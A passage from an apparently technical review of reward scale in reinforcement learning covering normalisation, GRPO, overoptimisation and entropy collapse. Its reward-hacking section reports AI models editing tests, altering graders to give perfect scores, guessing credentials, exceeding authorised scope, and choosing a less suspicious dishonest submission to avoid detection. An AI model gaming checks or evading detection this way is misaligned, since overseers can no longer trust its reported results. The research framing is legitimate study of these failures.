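R is the reward at each step and G is the return. The discount γ varies because it counts as zero at the last step of an episode. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps, with no discounting before the last step, and the only reward is 1 at the end. The variances of R and γ are then both about 0.01 and every return is 1, so σ is about 0.14 and rescaling makes the errors about seven times larger. If the final reward is 10 instead, σ is about 1.4 and the rescaled errors are the same as before.

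The method was tested on 57 Atari games, where training losses could differ by a factor of ten billion. In an ordinary agent, it made no meaningful difference to the scores, probably because Adam and careful tuning had already dealt with most of the problem. It helped much more when one network learned ten value functions with different discounts and reward scales. Without it, the functions with the largest errors dominated training. These results come from one run per game, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single game.

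The method can also be more stable than PopArt because it uses all past data instead of mostly recent data. In *Asterix*, the score resets to zero when it reaches a million, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's estimates jumped after these resets and its performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling remained stable.

Adding a constant to every reward causes a different problem, because the value function first has to learn a large average. In *Skiing*, which gives large negative rewards at every step, learning this average took about 500 million frames. Schaul and colleagues shortened the delay by starting the value function's predictions near the average return. In a preliminary test with three runs, the agent then exceeded human performance in under two billion frames.

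Other methods compress large numbers. The symlog function is

symlog(x) = sign(x) · log(|x| + 1)

The symlog function compresses large numbers, turning 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV3 uses symlog when predicting rewards and values so that the same settings work across tasks with different scales. DreamerV3 then converts its predictions back into ordinary units, so this compression, unlike clipping, need not change the goal.

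Averaging compressed returns and then converting the result back can underestimate the true average. Suppose a return is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000, so the correct value is 500. The average of the compressed returns is 3.45, which converts back to 31. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper on DreamerV3, lists a technique called "symexp twohot" that avoids this error. The network assigns probabilities to a set of widely spaced values, and the program uses those probabilities to average the values in their original units. DreamerV3 also rescales returns using percentiles, which makes it less sensitive to a few extreme results.

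### Normalising rewards within a group of answers

Language-model developers often use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes reward scale without a value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantages are 1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If the scores are 100, 0, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are 100 times larger and the advantages are the same. When all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero.

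A developer who uses this method therefore cannot mark a prompt as important by giving larger rewards for it. But the relative weights of different rewards for the same answer, like those Qian and colleagues varied, can still matter.

Normalisation also changes how reward scale relates to β. In the original version of GRPO, the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. Multiplying the rewards by ten leaves both the advantages and the penalty unchanged, so it no longer has the same effect as dividing β by ten. If a developer instead subtracts the penalty from the rewards before normalising them, the reward scale matters again because it changes the penalty's size relative to the rewards.

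Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones. If one of 16 answers is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the correct answer has an advantage of 3.9. If eight are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each correct answer has an advantage of 1. Some extra weight for a rare success is reasonable, but the division roughly doubles it. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, therefore subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives correct answers advantages of 0.94 and 0.5 in these two examples.

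Without the division, larger rewards produce larger advantages. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, while scores of 100, 0, 0 and 0 give 75 and −25. If all prompts use the same scale, Adam can cancel much of the difference. It cannot if some prompts have much larger rewards than others, because those prompts dominate the combined update.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a case where this made training unstable. The researchers wanted a model to answer a question only if its chance of being right was above a stated target p, and otherwise to abstain. A correct answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −p/(1 − p). With these rewards, answering has a positive expected reward exactly when the model's chance of being right is above p. But the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 when p is 0.5 to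 99 when p is 0.99.

Dividing by the standard deviation would hide this difference in some groups. If three answers are right and one is wrong, with no abstentions, the normalised advantages are 0.58 for the right answers and −1.73 for the wrong one, whatever the penalty. The researchers removed the division so that the size of the penalty would affect the advantages. The wrong answer's advantage is then −1.5 when p is 0.5 and −75 when p is 0.99. Groups with penalties this large caused sharp changes in the size of the gradient. Multiplying all rewards by one constant could not help because the ratio between the groups' advantages would stay the same.

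Their simplest solution was to multiply each target's rewards by 1 − p. A correct answer then earns 1 − p, a wrong one earns −p, and abstaining still earns 0. The best decision doesn't change, because each target's rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is now always 1, and in the example the wrong answer has an advantage of −0.75 at both targets.

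## Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward

When training includes a KL penalty, larger rewards move a policy further from its starting point. Whether this improves the policy's work depends on what the rewards measure. Developers usually train on a proxy reward, a measurable score (such as a reward model's output) that stands in for what they want. Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. Reward hacking usually means earning high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

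### Why quality can rise and then fall

Suppose a coding assistant has three ways to approach a task. A quick attempt solves it and passes the tests 10 percent of the time, and a careful attempt does so 50 percent of the time. The assistant can also edit the tests so that they always pass, which never solves the task. At first it makes quick attempts 90 percent of the time and careful ones 9.9 percent of the time, and it edits the tests once in a thousand tasks. The reward for each approach is how often it passes. Weighting the starting probabilities by exp(reward/β) gives the best policy under a KL penalty:

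| Reward scale divided by β | Quick attempts | Careful attempts | Edited tests | Tests passed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 52% | 42% | 5% | 32% | 26% |
| 7 | 29% | 53% | 18% | 47% | 29% |
| 10 | 6% | 38% | 56% | 76% | 19% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The pass rate keeps rising, but the share of tasks solved doubles and then falls almost to zero. At first, careful attempts replace quick ones, and test-editing is too rare to matter. But editing the tests always scores higher than a careful attempt, so each increase of 1 in the left-hand column multiplies the odds of editing the tests rather than making a careful attempt by about 1.65. The share of tasks solved starts to fall when reward and correctness stop being positively correlated across the policy's own responses.

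Ordinary noise in the score would not cause this fall. Suppose each score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average then has, on average, 2 points of extra quality and 2 points of error. Choosing high scores selects for error as well as quality, so quality rises by less than the score, but it still rises. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those with somewhat lower scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer ones were always better. The model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length at which extra words help.

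### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The harm that over-optimisation can do depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is light-tailed if extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rarer more slowly than any exponential.

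Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality and the error in the reward are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, yet their true quality is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

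This happens because a heavy tail lets a policy reach huge errors with little KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a policy raises its average reward by 10 by occasionally giving a response with an enormous error. If the reference policy gives such responses with a small probability q, and the new policy with a larger but still small probability a, the KL divergence is roughly a·log(a/q) − a nats, where log is the natural logarithm.

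| Size of error | How often the new policy makes it | Divergence if q = 1/size² (heavy tail) | Divergence if q = exp(−size) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats of KL divergence whichever error the policy uses. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger, so the KL penalty barely discourages them.

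Choosing a smaller reward scale does not solve this. The best policy weights each response by exp(reward/β), and with a heavy-tailed reward the average of that weight is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 only changes the effective β, so the average stays infinite. Capping the reward does work because it removes the tail. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case.

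Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but not that training will find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of these models, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then used a search algorithm to find strings that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

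This is reassuring about those models, but a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a flaw that appears once in a million responses. The reassuring theorem also assumes that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. A light-tailed reward can therefore still lead to overoptimisation, as in the coding example, where no reward exceeds 1.

### A reward model in place of people

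To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and paying people to judge them all is expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to pick the better response in each of many pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those picks. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

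They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. Nothing in the language model changes, but a larger n selects harder. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold scores:

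Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. This β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so it reaches the peak at about 147 samples.

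| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these constants, ten samples achieve most of the possible gain, and going from 147 to 1,000 does little harm. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000. The form still fit, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

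For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, d is about 2.7 at the peak, which is a divergence (d squared) of about 7.4 nats, and the whole gain is gone by about 55 nats. The curve cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve similar results, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

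Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation, as were those trained on more comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, presumably because it started out better, but the two peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that a more capable model might deliberately manipulate its proxy, which their models could not do, and that their curves might then no longer apply.

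Using a gold model also simplifies the problem. In ordinary training, a proxy can misrepresent the labellers' judgments, and the labellers can misjudge what they really want. This experiment measured only the first kind of error.

### Whether the curves hold elsewhere

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality, judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score, again rose and then fell. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the curve. The rise and fall therefore seems more general than the exact formula.

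Gao and colleagues could not say precisely how the amount of data changes the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. In their simplified theory, a policy's gain cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the limit is 4.2σ, and divergence beyond about 8.7 nats cannot raise it. With a hundred times as many comparisons, 30 million, the limit is only about a quarter higher, at 5.2σ, and is reached at about 13.3 nats.

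Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could produce. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root did about as well, so the data do not establish the exact formula there. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and have not yet tested the law by training a policy.

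### Checkable rewards and automatic graders

When agents are trained on automatic checks, there is no reward model to exploit, but incorrect work can still pass a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking the common failure in training research and coding agents. It adds that developers who release such agents rarely publish a runnable reward function, so outsiders cannot verify what the agents learned to maximise.

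Some of the best public evidence comes from laboratories' reports on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes computer-use tasks that accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related hacking then appeared in computer-use tasks held out from training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. It also found that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rates of any recent model.

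Some reward hacks produce suspiciously good scores, but others do not. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, mentions two cases in which the model altered a scoring system to always return perfect marks. In another case, the model passed over a nearly perfect but obviously dishonest submission for a less suspicious one, reasoning explicitly about avoiding detection.

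The newest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In a test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorised scope 48 percent of the time when tasks were difficult or impossible, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures a finished model's behaviour, not whether its training overoptimised a reward, though the two are probably related. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

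Controlled experiments can show more directly what longer training does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Another language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. In the other runs the grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria in each field.

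With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria that the whole panel rejected among those the grader had only just started to credit. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The errors were often simple, such as giving credit for one fact when a criterion required two.

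On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Both runs used the same model, questions and training settings, so whether longer training helped depended on the grader.

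*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares seven deliberately flawed checkers with an exact one on a task where 4-billion-parameter models explain the decisions of programmed rules. Its title indicates that the dangerous checkers are those that err towards approval. Training on the exact reward did not harm performance on other material, but it did not significantly improve it either, so an accurate reward can prevent overoptimisation without making the training useful.

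### Bounded and centred rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested one of the simplest remedies, which is to limit how much reward a response can earn. They subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt and pass the difference through a sigmoid function:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − reference score)))

A response that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and no response can earn more than 1. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on this reward and on several alternatives. The table shows how often another language model preferred each trained model's responses to the starting model's, adjusted for length.

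| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Response length compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Score rescaled with a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
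| Score from five reward models averaged into one | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

The figures of 0.1 and 70.8 percent compare the models after a full pass through the data, by which time training on the unchanged score had ruined one of them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid improves the best checkpoint of a run only slightly. Its main benefit is that it gives a developer more time to stop training before quality falls.

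The failure of clipping shows that a limit has to stay fixed. The clipping range was centred on a running mean, so the ceiling probably rose with the policy's scores. The sigmoid's ceiling, by contrast, is fixed relative to the reference response.

The sigmoid in effect shrinks the reward scale as the score improves. An extra point of score adds about 0.25 to the reward near the reference score, but only about 0.007 at 5 points above it. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, which, relative to the original score, acts like a coefficient of 0.02 near the reference score and about 0.75 at 5 points above it. This may explain why raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate in their experiments.

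Some of the sigmoid's benefit probably comes from stabilising training rather than from reducing overoptimisation. In a run with a model of 9 billion parameters, the unchanged score produced reward hacking at first, but then the proxy reward collapsed. Overoptimisation should keep the proxy reward high, so the collapse looks more like unstable training. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the value function, which predicts very large returns poorly. The sigmoid helped less with group relative policy optimisation, which has no value function, and this supports their explanation. With a fourth base model, Qwen3-4B, training was stable with or without the sigmoid.

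A bounded reward can still reward the wrong thing. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a model to answer mathematics questions with rewards between 0 and 1, which they also normalised. Accuracy rose from 43.4 to 57.2 percent when the reward was 1 for an answer that contained the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It fell from 43.4 to 41.7 percent when the reward instead measured how many words the answer shared with the reference answer.

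### Penalties, ensembles and better checks

KL penalties are the most common precaution, but Gao and colleagues found that theirs had only the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty kept the policy from diverging as far, but at any given divergence the gold score was about the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend on their other settings. If it holds generally, a developer who can tell when to stop could get the same benefit by halting an unpenalised run.

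A developer can also combine several reward models, in the hope that they will not all overrate the same response. Fu and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of five models into one worked fairly well, though not as well as the sigmoid. They note that in earlier research, ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

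Another approach is to collect new labels during training, so that the reward model learns about the kinds of response the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If the developer refreshes the proxy so that training uses k reward models in turn, each for an equal share of the distance d, the gain becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α at 1, β at 0.5 and d at 2.7, one reward model gives a gain of about 1.4, and four used in turn give about 3.2. These gains are calculated rather than measured, assuming that each new model is as good as the last and that distances add up. The formula must fail for large k, because the gain it gives grows without limit as k increases.

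Checking a few answers properly can help too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies when training on a faulty checker raises the reward but lowers correctness, and proposes auditing some responses to correct the updates. In simple one-step problems, this reduced hacking and increased correctness. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a second reward for resembling human demonstrations. On arithmetic puzzles in which a model could edit its own test file, this method nearly matched the accuracy of training on the true reward, with very little hacking, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained hacks. It depends on demonstrations that mostly show good behaviour.

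### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping needs a measure of quality that training does not optimise. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, stopping at step 200 would have prevented the weakly graded model from losing a quarter of its gain. The loss did not show in the training reward, which was still at or near its highest level at the end of the run.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign than repeated grading by a panel of three strong models. They have the policy write answers with the grading criteria in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns what the criteria require. In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. With a weak grader, the gap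 stopped closing partway through training. The method requires no outside judge, though four runs are limited evidence for it.

A held-out measure can miss the same flaws as the training reward, so a developer who relies on it may keep training a model that is getting worse. Even with the strong grader, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed overall quality without them preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

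### Reward size or length of training

In much of this evidence, the size of the reward makes no difference. Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest proxy score, so multiplying every score by 1,000 would not change the winner. The number of samples determines how strong the optimisation is. Gao and colleagues ran their main reinforcement-learning experiments without a KL penalty, and thought the scale of the proxy scores had probably not affected the results because the Adam optimiser cancels it. Mahmoud and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, which also removes the scale. Their model got worse because it trained for too long with a weak grader.

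Reward scale matters when training includes a fixed KL penalty. In the coding example, with β at 1, a reward scale of 7 comes close to the best possible result, while a scale of 20 produces a model that almost always edits the tests. Larger rewards make performance worse here even without more training, since the table assumes that training has already reached its optimum.

Without the penalty, increasing the scale of the reward can have the same effect as training for longer. In an idealised algorithm, each update multiplies the probability of an approach by exp(step size × reward), so one update with a reward of 10 has the same effect as ten updates with a reward of 1. With the larger reward, quality starts to decline sooner, but its peak is the same, and a developer who stops at the same divergence gets the same policy.

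In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker's quality of work falls because the employer raises the pay for output. Continued training can cause a similar decline in a policy, even if its reward function doesn't change.

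## Rewards that stop teaching

Training can also reach a point where rewards barely change a policy, whatever their size. "Learned indifference" is not an established term for this in reinforcement learning, and "indifference" already has another meaning in AI safety. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes ways of adjusting rewards so that an agent has no motive to influence a particular event, such as being switched off. The phrase "learned indifference" also suggests a change of attitude, when the cause may be simple arithmetic. Researchers can measure more specific things, such as how often a model's answers all earn the same score and how much those answers still vary.

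### Groups with equal scores

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores each answer against the others in its group, so when all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens whether four answers are all correct or all wrong. If they are all correct, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 1,000 also raises the group average to 1,000, so the advantages stay at zero.

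When each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a group of n answers has equal scores with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance that an answer is correct | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | Below 0.01% |
| 10% or 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 1% or 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

Losing the training signal matters little for prompts the model has mastered, but more for those it rarely solves. The policy can also still change when all answers to a prompt score the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems chosen because all the answers to each had scored the same. The KL penalty then dominated the updates and mainly kept the policy close to its reference.

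*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 28 to 45 percent of groups in mathematics training, every answer received the same reward, so the group produced no update. Across 245 runs, the share of these groups early in training explained 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a weak model on hard problems will both produce more all-wrong groups and finish with a lower score. The correlation therefore does not show how much harm the missing updates did.

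Some evidence suggests that equal scores are not the whole problem. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 prompts that earlier work had labelled unlearnable. Training discarded 68 percent of their groups for having equal scores, compared with 53 percent for learnable prompts. The remaining groups from the unlearnable prompts, about a third, still supplied usable updates.

### Dynamic sampling and other remedies

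*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling. The program generates answers to more prompts than it needs, discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The researchers added five techniques to GRPO one after another. Dynamic sampling, added last, brought the largest gain, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 percent. The gain from each technique might have been different if they had been added in another order.

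*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling required more computation without improving accuracy. It explains this by saying that the method can remove the correct answers to a prompt and keep the inferior ones. But DAPO keeps or discards all the answers to a prompt together, so either this explanation is wrong or the experiment tested a different method. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the stronger criticism that DAPO throws away hard prompts instead of learning from them. It proposes generating more answers to those prompts until some succeed.

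Developers can also avoid generating useless groups. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and colleagues, 2026) lists a method called GRESO, which decides whether to skip each prompt based on its past scores. GRESO reached about the same quality with 3.35 times fewer answers. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes reusing prompts that recently produced mixed results. The model learned faster but levelled off at the same accuracy as with ordinary training.

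Another approach is to stop comparing answers only with others in their group. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1. Training on an all-wrong group then makes each of its answers less likely, which on average shifts some probability to correct answers, if the model can produce any. In one of their ordinary runs with groups of four, all the answers scored the same in 69 percent of groups.

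Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, studied the opposite extreme, problems a model had solved in all eight attempts. They had the model write deliberately wrong solutions and put two in each group of eight, so that the correct answers could be compared with worse ones. The table compares each remedy with its team's baseline method. The tests differ, so gains in different rows are not directly comparable.

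| Remedy | Baseline score | Score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | 42% | 50% |
| Fixed advantages, groups of 4 (Nie and colleagues) | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| Fixed advantages, groups of 8 (Nie and colleagues) | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Deliberately wrong answers, 1.7B model (Yang and colleagues) | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Deliberately wrong answers, 4B model (Yang and colleagues) | 38.7% | 41.2% |

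Doubling the group size raised the baseline by 53 points (third row), more than the 45-point gain in the second row, but it required generating twice as many answers per prompt.

He and colleagues include an imaginary reward when calculating a group's average and standard deviation, without generating any more answers. If four correct answers each earn 1 and the imaginary reward is 0.5, the average is 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.2, and each real answer has an advantage of 0.5. If four wrong answers each earn 0 and the imaginary reward is 0.1, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. An imaginary reward of 100 would also give −0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. He and colleagues report gains of 4 to 6 percentage points.

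Yang and colleagues tried almost the same method, adding imaginary rewards of zero to all-correct groups. With three zeros, the smaller model's average score rose by 1.8 points, but the larger model's fell by 2.9. These results may differ from those of He and colleagues because He and colleagues also restored a signal to all-wrong groups, while Yang and colleagues trained only on problems the model could already solve. Imaginary rewards restore the size of the update without adding information about which answer is better.

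New remedies may also look best in their inventors' own tests. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two other remedies, RL-ZVP and LENS, with a GRPO baseline that already reuses prompts, and finds that both perform close to the baseline. On language tasks, RL-ZVP raised one small model's score from 28.7 to 29.0 and another's from 47.4 to 47.5.

### Reward ceilings

Solutions of different quality can earn the same reward. A program that barely passes its tests and an elegant one both earn 1, just as clipping gives a pellet and a ghost the same value in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Once a policy reliably earns the maximum reward, the reward no longer trains it to improve.

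GRPO's normalisation can recover a difference between scores that a soft ceiling has squeezed, but not one that a hard ceiling has erased. Suppose a sigmoid turns three good scores into 0.993 and an outstanding one into 0.9999. The rewards are nearly equal, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, the same as for three failures and a success. Normalisation magnifies meaningless differences just as much, so if four correct answers differ only by random error in a reward model's scores, that error produces a full-sized update.

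This may explain why Yang and colleagues got mixed results from finer rewards. They added extra scores to the basic reward for correctness and trained on the same mastered problems. Adding a reward model's score improved on ordinary GRPO by 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. Adding a score for sound reasoning improved the smaller model's result by 1.1 points but lowered the larger one's by 0.5. Rewarding answers for differing from one another made both models worse, by 1.0 and 3.6 points.

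### Early lock-in

A policy can also stop learning because it has stopped trying alternatives. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with two options whose rewards are always 1 and 0. Their algorithm subtracts a fixed baseline from each reward. With a baseline of −1, the adjusted rewards are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so choosing either option makes the policy more likely to choose it again. A few unlucky choices can then leave the policy stuck on the option with no reward. This happened in 5, 14 and 22 of 100 runs at three increasing step sizes.

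Chung and colleagues did not vary the size of the rewards. But scaling up the rewards and the baseline together acts like a larger step size, so it should cause more lock-in here. The choice of baseline matters even more, because with any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, every update favours the better option and lock-in no longer occurs. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves more generally that an algorithm is certain to reach the best policy only if it commits slowly to inferior actions.

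Researchers call the loss of variety in language models entropy collapse. Part of the cause is a limit on how far one round of updates can usefully raise a token's probability. DAPO points out that with the usual limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit. DAPO raised the limit to 28 percent, which kept entropy higher and added 2 points on the AIME.

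Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse in entropy. Reinforcing what worked leaves less probability for everything else. When they used an adjustable bonus to keep entropy near its original level, accuracy on the AIME kept improving and ended higher than without the bonus. But lower entropy is not always a bad sign. On a coding test, accuracy rose as entropy fell during the same kind of mathematics training, with a correlation of −0.89.

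A collapse in entropy does not show that the rewards were too large. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that entropy fell steadily in a 7-billion-parameter model even when the rewards were random, as long as training limited the size of the updates.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested how rare a useful action can be before reinforcement learning fails to teach it. The researchers trained small language models on text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures the better choice is to try another tool, such as a hammer. When the original training data showed this switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and reinforcement learning cut the models' already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The models relied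 more on the key because it kept earning rewards.

The researchers could predict whether a run would learn the switch from the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. Changing the learning rate altered how many successful groups a run needed, so changing the reward scale might too, although a reward of any size can't reinforce an action that the policy never takes.

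### Lost capacity to learn

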